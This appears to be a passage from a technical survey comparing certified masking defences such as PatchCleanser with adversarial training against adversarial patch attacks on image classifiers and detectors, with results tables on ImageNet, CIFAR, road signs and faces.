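Xiang and colleagues trained their classifiers with Cutout, an existing technique that blanks out randomly placed squares of the training images. They used two 128×128 squares on each 224×224 image. Each square has four times the area of the 64×64 masks that PatchCleanser uses against a 32×32 patch. Cutout adds hardly any training time because it doesn't search for good positions for the squares.

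The table gives certified accuracy with and without Cutout. The patches cover 2% of the image for ImageNet and Flowers-102, and 2.4% for the other datasets. Flowers-102 contains photographs of flowers, CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, each centred on one digit.

| Dataset | ResNet, no Cutout | ResNet, Cutout | Transformer, no Cutout | Transformer, Cutout |
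|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 41.6% | 53.0% | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| Flowers-102 | 61.0% | 84.8% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.4% | 78.8% | 77.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.8% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 69.2% |
| SVHN | 0.9% | 65.3% | 18.4% | 71.7% |

The transformer gained less on most datasets because it started from a higher level. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to transformers already being more robust to masking. On SVHN, the ResNet without Cutout classified 96.6% of clean images correctly with the defence running, but almost none had a certificate. A mask can probably hide enough of a digit to make an 8 look like a 3.

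Cutout did not harm clean accuracy in these tests. On CIFAR-10, the defended ResNet's clean accuracy rose from 94.3% to 97.8%.

Newer masking defences still rely on similar training. In 2025, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned their CertMask classifiers with Cutout. *MRCert* trained its classifier on images with one or two masks, but its round-trip guarantee requires correct predictions under as many as four, so training with three or four might raise its round-trip certified accuracy.

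### Searching for the worst masks

A random square often lands on the background, where it teaches the classifier little. A single wrong prediction out of 666 costs an image its certificate, so it makes sense to train on the masks that cause the most trouble. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, proposed a way to find them called Greedy Cutout. For each training image, it works as follows:

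1. Apply each of the defence's 36 masks on its own and keep the one that gives the highest loss.
2. Leave that mask in place, add each of the other 35 in turn, and again keep the one that gives the highest loss.
3. Train the classifier on the image with both masks.

Greedy Cutout takes 36 + 35 = 71 forward passes, compared with 666 for trying every combination. However, it can miss the worst pair. Suppose a classifier recognises a bicycle by its wheels. Hiding one wheel gives a loss of 0.5, because the other is still visible, while hiding the frame gives 0.9. Greedy Cutout keeps the mask over the frame and then adds one over a wheel, for a loss of 1.4. Hiding both wheels might have given 2.5, but the search never tries that pair.

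A faster version narrows the search with larger masks. Against a patch covering 3% of the image, the defence can use either nine large masks of 100×100 pixels or 36 small masks of 69×69, and four small masks together cover each large one. The search tries the nine large masks, then only the four small ones that cover the worst of them. It keeps the worst small mask in place and repeats both steps to choose a second mask, which takes 2 × (9 + 4) = 26 passes in total. The classifier trains on two versions of the image, one with two large masks and one with two small ones.

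The next table compares several ways of choosing the masks. It gives certified accuracy for a ResNet with 36 masks, against 3% patches on ImageNet and 2.4% patches on the other datasets.

| Training masks | Extra forward passes | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Cutout | 0 | 50.9% | 77.8% | 55.5% |
| Random pairs of the defence's 36 masks | 0 | 49.0% | 73.8% | 50.4% |
| Masks over the most influential region | 4 | 51.1% | 79.6% | 55.8% |
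| Greedy Cutout, two mask sizes | 26 | 56.6% | 84.3% | 67.5% |
| Greedy Cutout, 36 masks | 71 | 57.6% | 84.9% | 69.5% |
| Every combination of the 36 masks | 666 | – | 85.1% | 69.3% |

Searching for high-loss masks clearly helped, and the greedy search did about as well as trying every combination. Training on random pairs of the defence's own masks did slightly worse than ordinary Cutout, so using those masks was not enough by itself. Cutout's squares were larger, which may have made up for not matching the masks used in certification. Using Grad-CAM to find and mask the region that most influenced the prediction hardly improved on Cutout.

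For the ImageNet transformer, Greedy Cutout with two mask sizes raised certified accuracy against 3% patches from 58.1% to 62.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.0%. Better training can also make the system faster to run. With nine masks, the greedily trained transformer certified 57.7% of images, almost as many as the Cutout-trained one certified with 36, although its clean accuracy was 2 points lower.

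A more thorough search for the worst masks can lower certified accuracy. Saha and colleagues expected training on the worst of all 666 combinations to be close to the best possible, but for the transformer on CIFAR-10 it gave 89.5% certified accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the greedy search over the same masks. The greedy search may do better because the very worst masks often hide the whole object and leave the classifier nothing useful to learn from.

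No training method can recover an object that the masks hide completely. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy was generally higher for larger objects. It ranged from 4% to 100% across classes, and object size explained only part of the difference.

Greedy Cutout had a smaller advantage in a later test on photographs with several labels. In *PatchDEMUX*, fine-tuning with either random or greedy masks raised certified average precision by 6 to 7 points, and greedy masks did better by almost one point.

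### Adversarial training with a finite set of attacks

Greedy Cutout approximates a min-max objective much like the one for adversarial training:

min over θ of E[ max over i, j of L(θ, x with masks i and j, y) ]

The inner maximum is taken over pairs of masks instead of patch contents and positions. Greedy Cutout starts its search in nearly the same way as DOA's search with a grey rectangle, but then adds a second mask instead of filling the first with adversarial content. The two approaches can take similar amounts of computation. Greedy Cutout uses 71 forward passes, and the 25 PGD steps that Rao and colleagues used for each patch are equivalent to about 75 forward passes.

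The set of masks is small enough to check completely. Cross-entropy is below ln 2, or about 0.69, exactly when the true label has a probability above one half. If the highest loss over all 666 masked versions of an image is below 0.69, the classifier labels every version correctly and the image is certified. An adversarial patch attack tries only some of the possible patches, so a loss below 0.69 on the worst patch it finds does not guarantee correct predictions on the others.

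A poor search during training therefore affects the two methods differently. If Greedy Cutout misses a damaging pair of masks, the classifier may fail on that pair, which would lower certified accuracy, but the certificates will still be valid because the final check covers all 666 combinations. If PGD misses a damaging patch in training, a similar attack may also miss it in testing, and the developer will then overestimate the classifier's robustness.

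The check has to be run on the test images, because a low loss on masked training images does not guarantee correct predictions on new ones.

### Mask-aware training on road signs

Road signs are hard to protect with a masking defence because the part that distinguishes one sign from another is often small and central. In November 2026, Saxena and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 signs from GTSRB, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and a small network with five convolutional layers, trained from scratch.

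Each of the four masks over the centre, on its own, made the normally trained small network misread at least half of the signs. At least one of those masks appears in 138 of the 666 combinations, and the classifier has to be right on all 666 for a sign to be certified. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test received a certificate.

Saxena and colleagues train the classifier on images covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, a method they call mask-aware training. They draw one mask from all 36 with equal probability. They draw the other from the 16 inner masks half the time and from all 36 otherwise. This favours the centre only slightly, raising the share of training images with at least one of the four central masks from 21% to 27%.

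The table shows the results. The last two columns give accuracy on images that carry an adversarial patch.

| Network and training | Clean, with defence | Certified | Patched, no defence | Patched, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, mask-aware | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
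| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

For the ResNet-50, mask-aware training raised certified accuracy by 55 points and lowered defended clean accuracy by 2.4 points. Every training image had masks applied, and leaving some unmasked might recover part of the lost clean accuracy.

The 55 points overstate what mask-aware training adds to existing methods. Saxena and colleagues label the normally trained networks as the original PatchCleanser, although Xiang and colleagues used Cutout by default. Saxena and colleagues mention Cutout and Greedy Cutout but tested neither on road signs. On SVHN, another dataset where a small symbol decides the class, Cutout alone had raised a ResNet's certified accuracy from 0.9% to 65.3%. Saha and colleagues found that training with random pairs of the defence's masks did slightly worse than Cutout. The road sign study is good evidence that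 a masking defence needs a classifier trained on partly hidden images, but it does not show that mask-aware training is the best choice, and Greedy Cutout might well do better.

The study has other limits. Saxena and colleagues used 2,000 of the 12,630 test images, so the 60.0% has a margin of error of about 2 points. That is small compared with the gain, but it doesn't include variation between training runs, because they trained each network only once per method. They also used only digital patches.

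### Accuracy under actual patches

Mask-aware training raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on patched images from 74.6% to 85.7% with the masking defence running. This is much weaker evidence than the certified accuracy, because Saxena and colleagues optimised the patches against the classifier without that defence. They optimised each patch for 100 steps at one random location.

An attacker who knew about the masks could do better. Suppose the normally trained classifier classifies a 50 sign as 80 whenever a mask hides the digits. If the attacker puts the patch over the digits, any mask that hides the patch also hides the digits, so the classifier outputs "80". The patch then only has to produce "80" under the remaining masks. If it does, all 36 predictions agree and the defence returns the wrong speed limit. A patch placed at random and optimised without regard to the masks would rarely exploit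 this weakness.

The true robust accuracy of the defended ResNet-50 on these images lies between 4.8% and 74.6% after normal training, and between 60.0% and 85.7% after mask-aware training. These ranges overlap, so the results do not prove that mask-aware training raised true robust accuracy. It very probably did, because the normally trained classifier makes so many mistakes on masked signs. An attack on the complete defence would narrow both ranges.

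Even an attack that ignores the masks can lower accuracy further when given more computation. Xiang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images using patches made to fool an undefended transformer. PatchCleanser kept 77.2% accuracy when the attack used 100 steps at one random location, and 69.9% when it used 200 steps and ten locations. Certified accuracy on the same images was 63.6%. The road sign test used the same number of steps and locations as the weaker attack.

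### Why hiding pixels is enough here

Training on hidden regions may help even though training on patches with random colours gave Rao and colleagues little or no robustness. In their test, the classifier's input included the attacker's pixels, and with them the false evidence for another class.

PatchCleanser masks the patch before the classifier makes the predictions the proof relies on, so the classifier only has to recognise an object with a piece missing. Cutout and mask-aware training both teach it to do this.

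The road sign results also show that mask-aware training gives little protection without double masking. When Saxena and colleagues turned double masking off, the training raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on patched images by only 4 points, from 76.6% to 80.7%, and lowered the small network's from 76.1% to 70.0%. Double masking didn't help on its own either, and slightly reduced accuracy on patched images when the classifier had been trained normally.

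Adversarial training would not directly solve the certification problem either. None of the 666 images in the check contains an adversarial pixel, so a classifier that resists misleading patches can still fail the check if it cannot read a sign when the digits are hidden.

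## When the real attack differs from the assumed one

To train or certify a classifier, a developer has to guess the size, shape and number of the attacker's patches. The real attack may differ from that guess, and cameras introduce further differences. An adversarially trained classifier may still resist an attack that was missing from its training, but this has to be tested. A certificate applies only to a defined set of attacks, although the classifier may well withstand some others.

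### Larger patches than expected

Wu and colleagues trained face classifiers against adversarial rectangles covering about 10% of the image, then attacked them with square patches covering up to 25% of it. They used Brown and colleagues' universal attack, with a chosen target class and random patch positions. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Training | 5% patch | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
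| Normal | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| DOA, 100×50, exhaustive search | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% | 24.2% |
| DOA, 100×50, gradient shortlist | 98.4% | 96.8% | 87.4% | 57.5% | 24.6% |
| DOA, 70×70, exhaustive search | 98.4% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 63.2% | 44.1% |
| DOA, 70×70, gradient shortlist | 97.5% | 96.3% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 31.3% |

At the training size, the four DOA classifiers are within two percentage points of one another. At twice that size, they range from 57.5% to 92.2%, and the best one at 20% is not the best at 25%. A developer who tested only the expected size could not tell which classifier had a margin of safety.

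Some of the fall is probably unavoidable, since a patch covering 25% of the image measures 112×112 pixels and can hide most of a face. But a patch tailored to each image would probably have reduced accuracy more than a universal one. Accuracy fell less steeply on road signs. A classifier trained on 7×7 rectangles, about 5% of the image, was 90.7% accurate against patches of that size, 72.3% against patches covering 20% of the image and 58.7% against patches covering 25%.

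A certificate may not hold if the patch is even one pixel wider than assumed. PatchCleanser's masks for a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 image measure 9×9 and start every five columns. A 6×6 patch that starts at column 4 ends at column 9, but the mask at column 0 stops at column 8 and the next starts at column 5, so neither hides the whole patch. The same happens at four of the 27 possible starting columns and four of the 27 starting rows. One mask still hides the whole patch at 23 × 23 = 529 of the 729 positions, but an attacker who knows the masks will choose one of the other 200.

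The defence might still work against the larger patch. The best mask leaves at most 11 of the patch's 36 pixels visible, and an attacker may struggle to fool a good classifier with so few. Xiang and colleagues warn that underestimating the patch size will undermine robustness, but do not measure by how much.

Overestimating the patch size is safer than underestimating it. If a developer sets PatchCleanser for 64×64 patches on ImageNet and the attacker uses a 32×32 patch, every proof still holds because the smaller patch fits inside the larger one. Certified accuracy is 46.1%, compared with 62.1% if the developer had set it for 32×32 patches, while clean accuracy hardly changes.

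### Other shapes

A certificate against a square patch also covers any shape that fits inside the square, but a different shape with the same area may need a certificate for a much bigger square. For example, a diamond of 25 pixels is seven pixels across, so covering it requires a certificate against 7×7 squares, which have almost twice the area.

With interval bounds, a developer can instead check the diamond directly by assigning the interval from 0 to 1 only to the pixels under it. Chiang and colleagues did this for several shapes, using networks they had trained only on squares. The table gives the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

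| Shape | CIFAR-10, 16 pixels | CIFAR-10, 25 pixels | MNIST, 16 pixels | MNIST, 25 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 36.9% | 30.3% | 69.4% | 59.7% |
| Parallelogram | 36.3% | 30.7% | 70.2% | 55.2% |
| Diamond | 35.7% | 30.1% | 68.1% | 53.6% |
| Line | 32.1% | 29.0% | 46.7% | 32.4% |
| Worst rectangle | 29.0% | 25.1% | 55.4% | 50.9% |

Some of the rectangles had slightly more pixels than the squares, which explains part of their lower figures. On CIFAR-10, the 16-pixel rectangles lost 8 points, more than the maximum of 6 that Chiang and colleagues report. The 25-pixel lines lost 27 points on MNIST, so the paper's description of the transfer as surprisingly good is a little generous. A long line may do so much damage because it can cross or imitate several strokes of a digit.

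These figures come from new proofs for each shape. The images certified against lines may not be the same as those certified against squares, so the share certified against both may be lower than either figure.

PatchCleanser can also handle a patch of unknown shape if the developer changes the masks. Xiang and colleagues considered every rectangle covering up to 1% of a 224×224 image, from a 1×224 strip to a 22×22 square, and showed that each fits inside at least one of six larger rectangles. For example, a rectangle 10 pixels high can be at most 50 wide, so it fits inside their 12×83 rectangle. On 500 ImageNet images, the defence certified 49.8% against any rectangle of up to 1%, compared with 68.2% against a 1% square alone. The result is 18 points lower mostly because the masks have to hide more of the image.

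DOA needs no change when the patch has a new shape, but its robustness has to be measured for each shape. Wu and colleagues attacked their classifiers through masks shaped like a triangle, a heart, and a group of triangles with a circle, and report that the robustness carried over, even to a heart covering 8% of a face. The shape used in training can still matter. Against the stop-sign stickers, training with exhaustive search and 50 PGD steps gave 88.5% accuracy with 7×7 squares but 73.5% with 10×5 rectangles. With 20 steps, the rectangles gave 85% and the squares 79%, so neither shape is reliably better.

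### More than one patch

To withstand two patches, PatchCleanser has to use pairs of masks, and the classifier has to be right under every combination of four.

Xiang and colleagues tested certification against one and two patches on 500 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they certified 63.2% of images against one patch covering 2% of the image, but 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each. On CIFAR-10, the figure fell from 91.2% to 76.6%. The total patch area is the same in each comparison, so the loss comes from the attacker's freedom to put the two patches in different places.

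### Clothing and other textures

An attack may also cover far more of the image than a patch does. Wu and colleagues tested DOA against an extreme case, faint noise on every pixel. When the noise could change each colour value by up to 4/255, the undefended face classifier was 1.7% accurate and the DOA classifiers were between 0.4% and 3.4% accurate. Wu and colleagues call DOA largely unhelpful against such noise. That description fits the face results better than the road-sign results, where DOA raised accuracy from 61.6% to between 77% and 80%.

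Adversarial clothing lies between a patch and whole-image noise, because it can cover most of a person with strong colours. The evidence on clothing here comes from attacks meant to make an object detector miss a person, so the figures below may not apply to classifiers.

PBCAT, a training method Li presented at ICCV 2025, combines patches with faint noise. For about half the objects in an image, the developer places a patch at random within the object's bounding box and divides the patch into 64 squares. The 32 squares with the largest gradients become adversarial, and the others keep the original image. The developer then adds noise of up to 4/255 to the whole image, which exposes the detector to changes over a large area without destroying the object.

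Li tested the detector Faster R-CNN on people carrying a patch, and on computer-generated people wearing a repeating adversarial pattern or adversarial camouflage. The attacks were adapted to each defence. The table gives average precision.

| Training | Patch | Repeating pattern | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Square patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Faint noise only | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
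| Square patches and noise | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

(A second table in the paper gives PBCAT 63.3% against the repeating pattern.)

Training on square patches alone gave almost no protection against clothing attacks. But it did not help against patches either, so the cause may be poor training rather than a limit of patch training itself. PBCAT's usual settings let a training patch change each pixel value by at most 64/255, about a quarter of the full range, whereas the attacker's patch had no such limit. A test with unrestricted, well-optimised patches would settle the question better.

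When Li doubled the side length of the training patches, average precision fell from 78.3% to 63.4% against patches and from 50.8% to 24.6% against the repeating pattern. Li suggests that the larger patches destroyed too much of each object for the detector to learn from.

The gain also depends on the detector. With DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, PBCAT reached 56.8% against camouflage but only 16.8% against the repeating pattern. Still, PBCAT did much better than the ten defences Li compared it with, most of them filters designed to detect a patch. On Faster R-CNN, none of the ten scored above 6% against either kind of clothing.

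Filtering worked better in a study that combined it with adversarial training. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, April 2026) splits each image into fine, medium and coarse detail using a wavelet transform, which measures how strongly neighbouring areas differ at each scale. Patches and adversarial clothing had unusually strong detail at most scales. The defence blurs any region where the detail exceeds a threshold, then passes the image to a detector trained against faint noise.

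The filter blurs strong colours, but an attacker can escape it by using low-contrast ones. When Zhang and colleagues limited a patch to values between about 0.42 and 0.59, with the filter in place, average precision fell to 58.8% for a normally trained detector but stayed at 92.7% for a noise-trained one, because noise training had prepared it for weak changes.

The filter was tested against three adaptive attacks, and the lowest result was kept. With the filter, the noise-trained Faster R-CNN scored 88.0% against the patch, 70.1% against the repeating pattern and 54.6% against camouflage. Without it, the detector scored 55.5%, 29.1% and 39.6%, close to Li's figures for noise training alone, so a rough comparison with PBCAT is reasonable. The filter did better than PBCAT against the patch and the repeating pattern, and about the same against camouflage. But three attacks are not many, and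 earlier filters also looked strong until someone designed a better attack.

Masking certificates offer little help here. A mask large enough to hide a patterned shirt and trousers would hide most of the person too.

### Printing, viewpoint and lighting

An attacker who prints a patch cannot control its pixels exactly. To compensate, attackers optimise the patch over random transformations, as Brown and colleagues did for the toaster sticker. The resulting patch works under many conditions, but it is usually weaker in any one of them than a patch made for that condition alone.

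Wu and colleagues test only digitally because printing makes an attack harder, and Li reasons the same way. The argument is sound if photographs of the patched and clean signs differ only inside the patch. A digital attacker could then have chosen the same pixel values, so the worst digital patch would be at least as harmful as any printed patch.

However, a tester has only the worst patch that the attack found. Like certificates, the argument also requires the rest of the photograph to stay the same, and a real camera may change it. A bright sticker can make the automatic exposure darken the whole picture, and lens blur spreads a sticker's colours into the pixels around it.

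A developer can allow for blur by assuming a larger patch. If the colours of a 32-pixel patch spread by two pixels on each side, the masks should cover a 36-pixel patch. If the exposure changes, PatchCleanser's proof still holds as long as the classifier passes the check on an image of the scene with the new exposure and no patch. To estimate how often it passes, the developer can darken the test images and run the 666 predictions again.

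### Realistic tests on road signs

Like the clothing studies, the REAP benchmark of Hingun tests detectors instead of classifiers. After matching each patch to the angle of the sign, Hingun adjusts its brightness:

rendered patch = α · patch + β

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, colours from 0 to 1 become colours from 0.1 to 0.6, so the attacker loses half the contrast. Hingun chose the rendering method by comparing simulated patches with real ones on 44 pairs of photographed signs, but did not test any defence on those photographs.

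Hingun made one patch for each of 100 classes of sign, using five images per class. The table gives the share of signs that each detector found and labelled correctly.

| Detector and training | No patch | 10×10 inches | 10×20 inches | Two of 10×20 inches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, normal | 95.7% | 84.6% | 77.6% | 50.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarial | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 86.1% |
| YOLOF, normal | 81.5% | 66.3% | 57.3% | 27.2% |
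| YOLOF, adversarial | 79.0% | 77.5% | 72.9% | 42.3% |
| DINO, normal | 85.9% | 68.0% | 64.6% | 37.2% |
| DINO, adversarial | 90.6% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 96.4% |

Adversarial training almost cancelled the effect of the smallest patch but helped less against two large ones, especially for YOLOF. Strangely, DINO found more signs with patches than without. Hingun suspects that it overfitted to some of the training patches. It may have learned to treat a patch as a clue that a sign is present, which would help only while the attacker's patches resemble those used in training.

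Hingun therefore tried a stronger attack, with a separate 10×10-inch patch for each sign. This test grouped the signs into 11 classes by shape and size. The adversarially trained Faster R-CNN withstood 94.9% of attacks with one patch per class and 84.0% with one per sign. The figures were 82.3% and 71.8% for YOLOF, and 99.9% and 97.3% for DINO. Hingun treats the stronger attack as a limit on what any attacker could achieve, but that is only guaranteed if the patch for every sign is perfectly optimised, and the patches this attack found may not have been.

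Simpler digital tests made the attacks look much more dangerous. When Hingun pasted drawings of signs onto photographs and attacked the drawings, the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN withstood only 56.1% of attacks with the smallest patch. The sign classes also ranked differently by vulnerability, so a developer who used this test to decide which signs to protect could easily choose the wrong ones.

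Lighting accounted for more of the difference than viewing angle. Without the brightness adjustment, the patches lowered average precision by a further 17 points for YOLOF and 15 for Faster R-CNN. Adding random colour changes or noise while optimising the patches had little effect. For the normally trained Faster R-CNN, the share of signs found stayed between 83.9% and 84.6%.

The certified patch sizes are also modest compared with the sizes given in inches. On a stop sign 36 inches across, a 10×10-inch patch covers about 8% of a tight square crop around the sign, and two 10×20-inch patches would cover 31%. The CIFAR-10 and road sign certificates discussed earlier are for patches covering 2.4%.

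### Tests with printed attacks

Li tested two versions of Faster R-CNN, one trained normally and one trained with PBCAT, on four videos of people in printed adversarial clothing, filmed indoors and outdoors. The normally trained version often missed these people, while the PBCAT version found them in most frames. This is encouraging, but the videos came from the researchers who had designed the clothing, so the patterns were not made to fool PBCAT. Zhang and colleagues' tests on recorded videos have the same limitation.

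For classifiers, the printed-patch test by Gittings and colleagues is more direct, but they too used a patch they had not optimised against the defended network. A stronger test would be to optimise a new patch against that network, print it and photograph it at several distances and in different light.

Printing a patch could also test the assumptions behind a certificate. A developer could photograph a scene from a tripod with and without the patch, run the certification check on the clean photograph, and measure how much the pixels outside the patch changed. If the model then mislabelled a certified scene when the patch was present, the proof would still be correct, but its assumption that only the pixels inside the patch change would not have held in the photographs.

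### Patches in noisy photographs

Photographs taken in poor light often contain noise, which changes pixels across the whole image. Kumar and Agarwal added artificial noise to 5,000 ImageNet images carrying ready-made patches and tested ten ordinary classifiers. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 82.7% on clean images to 60.9% on patched ones. Adding Gaussian noise to the patched images reduced it to 19.7%, and adding impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, reduced it to 12.5%. A vision transformer did much better, with 85.1% accuracy on clean images, 82.7% with a patch, 68.2% with a patch and Gaussian noise, and 62.8% with a patch and impulse noise.

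Kumar and Agarwal do not report accuracy with noise alone, so noise may account for most of the extra loss in accuracy. Their attack success rates are more informative because they appear to count only images that received the patch's target label. ResNet-50's rate, for example, was only 7% when its accuracy was 60.9%. With noise added, the rate rose to between 28% and 30%. Noise alone is unlikely to produce one particular wrong label that often, which suggests that the noise made the patches more effective.

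None of the ten classifiers was trained or certified against patches, so the experiment doesn't show how well either defence would work. For adversarial training, a developer could add noise to the patched training images and repeat the attacks on noisy test images. PatchCleanser's proof applies to a noisy photograph if the classifier labels that photograph correctly under every pair of masks before the attacker adds the patch. A classifier that can handle masked regions only in noise-free photographs would lose many of its certificates.

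## Comparing the two defences and choosing between them

Rao and colleagues trained a classifier for German road signs on adversarial patches, and it kept 89.6% accuracy under their strongest attack. Saxena and colleagues trained another on masked images and put it inside PatchCleanser, which certified 60.0% of the signs. The higher figure does not show that adversarial training produced the safer classifier, because the two tests differed in nearly everything except the kind of sign.

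| | Adversarial training | PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8×8 on a 32×32 image (6.25%) | 20×20 on a 128×128 image (2.4%) |
| Allowed positions | 336, all off the central 10×10 pixels | all 11,881 |
| Network | ResNet-20, from scratch | ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet |
| Test images | 1,273 | 2,000 |
| Clean accuracy | 97.6% | 93.7% |
| Direction of the bound | at most 89.6% | at least 60.0% |

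These differences do not all favour the same classifier. Rao and colleagues made their test harder by using the larger patch, but easier by keeping it away from the symbol in the middle of the sign. The same restriction would have helped PatchCleanser, whose masks would not have needed to cover the centre, because every allowed patch would fit under a mask that stays in the border. The central masks did the most damage to the normally trained network, so certified accuracy might well have been much higher without them.

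Suppose both classifiers face only patches that fall within both threat models, which means patches that cover 2.4% of the image and stay off the centre. PatchCleanser's 60.0% is still a lower bound on its robust accuracy, but the adversarially trained classifier's 89.6% is no longer an upper bound, because a smaller patch is a weaker attack. The true robust accuracy against these patches could be anywhere from 0% to 97.6% for the adversarially trained classifier, and from 60.0% to 93.7% for the PatchCleanser system.

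Further attacks on the adversarially trained classifier could prove that it is less robust than the PatchCleanser system, but not that it is more robust, however many patches it withstood. An attack would prove the classifier less robust if it pushed the classifier's accuracy below 60.0% on the same images, within a threat model shared by both defences.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

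A fair comparison would use:

- the same network, starting weights, image resolution and training images
- the same test images
- the same patch size, number of patches and allowed positions
- the same attack budget, with each attack aimed at the complete system, masks included
- several training runs of each method.

It would report clean accuracy and empirical robust accuracy for every system, and certified accuracy wherever a proof exists.

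One way to compare the two defences is to train three versions of the same ResNet-50 design, one normally, one on adversarial patches and one on masked images, and test each with and without double masking. Saxena and colleagues ran four of these six combinations, but their attack did not account for the masks. Adding the adversarially trained version and an attack on the full defence, including the masks, would complete the experiment.

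### Tests under the same patches

Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Developers of certified defences mostly compare certified accuracies with one another, as Lyu and colleagues did in 2025. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang and colleagues say they do not need to implement adaptive attacks because certified accuracy is already a lower bound on accuracy under attack. That is true of their defence, but it leaves readers without a figure to compare with the results of adversarial training. Chiang and colleagues left out adversarial training partly because of the computation it requires. Rao and colleagues judged the certified accuracies of 2020 too low for many practical uses and did not test a certified defence.

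The closest comparison is the stop-sign test by Wu and colleagues, in which DOA did much better than randomised smoothing under the same sticker attack. But randomised smoothing certifies robustness only to small changes across the whole image, so the test did not include a certified patch defence.

*Anomaly Unveiled* (2024) compares an empirical defence with two certified ones, column bands and PatchGuard, but the empirical defence is not adversarial training. The attack also appears weak, because the defended ResNet-50 kept 63.6% accuracy on ImageNet against 38×38 patches and 68.9% against 47×47 patches, whereas a well-optimised larger patch should be at least as effective as a smaller one.

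A certified accuracy from one paper can still settle a comparison with an empirical accuracy from another, because the first is a lower bound on robust accuracy and the second is an upper bound. Levine and Feizi noted that they certified about 14% of ImageNet images using column bands, roughly the accuracy to which Chiang and colleagues had reduced local gradient smoothing. Column bands were therefore probably at least as robust as local gradient smoothing, although their clean accuracy was lower.

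The same reasoning applies to adversarial training on ImageNet. Li and Ji trained a VGG-19 with a patch generator, and it kept 56.9% accuracy against 32×32 patches on 224×224 images. PatchCleanser with a vision transformer has a certified accuracy of 62.1% against patches of that size, so it is more robust than that VGG-19. The comparison holds even though Li and Ji used a fairly weak attack, because a stronger one could only lower the 56.9%.

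This comparison ranks two systems but not the two methods. The VGG-19's clean accuracy was only 62.2% after adversarial training, so even perfect robustness would barely have matched the transformer's certified accuracy. With a ResNet inside PatchCleanser, certified accuracy is 53.0%, which is below the VGG-19's empirical figure, so the results don't show which of those two systems is more robust. Adversarially training the same transformer on the full ImageNet training set would be a much better test.

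### Paying in training or at prediction

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation once, during training, while most masking and voting defences add computation to every prediction. The table measures computation in forward passes, again counting a gradient as three. The last column gives the computation needed to measure robustness on one test image.

| Defence | Training cost, relative to normal | Passes per prediction | Passes per test image |
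|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, random search | about 18 times | 1 | 42,000 |
| PatchCleanser, random masks | about the same | 36 to 666 | 666 |
| PatchCleanser, Greedy Cutout | about 25 times | 36 to 666 | 666 |
| Column bands on CIFAR-10 | about the same | 32 | 32 |
| BagCert | about the same | 1 | 1 |

In adversarial training, making a patch with 25 colour updates and a random location search takes 100 passes. Half the images in each batch carry a patch, so the average number of passes per image rises from 3 to 53. The full test attack makes 6,000 updates at seven passes each with full location search, for a total of 42,000 passes. Certifying the same image takes 666 passes, and nobody has to repeat the check when a better attack comes out.

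Adversarial training can soon require less extra computation in total than PatchCleanser, which adds computation to every prediction. Rao and colleagues trained on 35,600 road signs for 200 epochs, so making the patches took about 356 million extra passes. PatchCleanser needs at least 35 extra passes per prediction. If both defences used the same network, PatchCleanser would match the training total after about 10 million predictions, which a camera classifying ten signs a second would reach in 12 days. The training also runs in a data centre, whereas PatchCleanser's extra passes run on the car's own hardware.

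The number of passes is only a rough measure of certification time, because networks differ in size. Metzen and Yatsura report that BagCert certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 43 seconds, with one pass per image. Column bands used 32 passes per image but took only 28 seconds, because their network was much smaller. With square blocks instead of columns, the time rose to 788 seconds. A developer should therefore measure the time on the hardware that will run the system.

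A system that only needs a label can run the network once and skip the separate interval-bound check for each patch position, though Metzen and Yatsura also count those checks as part of the computation needed for prediction. The main drawbacks of interval bounds are the computation they require in training and the loss of clean accuracy.

### Clean accuracy

With both kinds of defence, the loss in clean accuracy varies. The table compares each defended system with a normally trained network of the same type.

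| Dataset and defence | Normal | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with full search | 90.3% | 91.2% |
| Road signs (GTSRB), adversarial training with random search | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| Faces of ten people, adversarial training with a generator | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training with a generator | 76.6% | 62.2% |
| CIFAR-10, interval bounds for 5×5 patches | 66.5% | 33.9% |
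| CIFAR-10, PatchCleanser with a transformer | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Road signs (GTSRB), PatchCleanser with mask-aware training | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| ImageNet, PatchCleanser with a transformer | 84.8% | 83.9% |

The large loss of accuracy from adversarial training on ImageNet may come mostly from the small training set. Among certified defences, the loss tends to be larger for those that restrict the classifier itself, such as those based on interval bounds, than for PatchCleanser, which only hides part of the image at a time.

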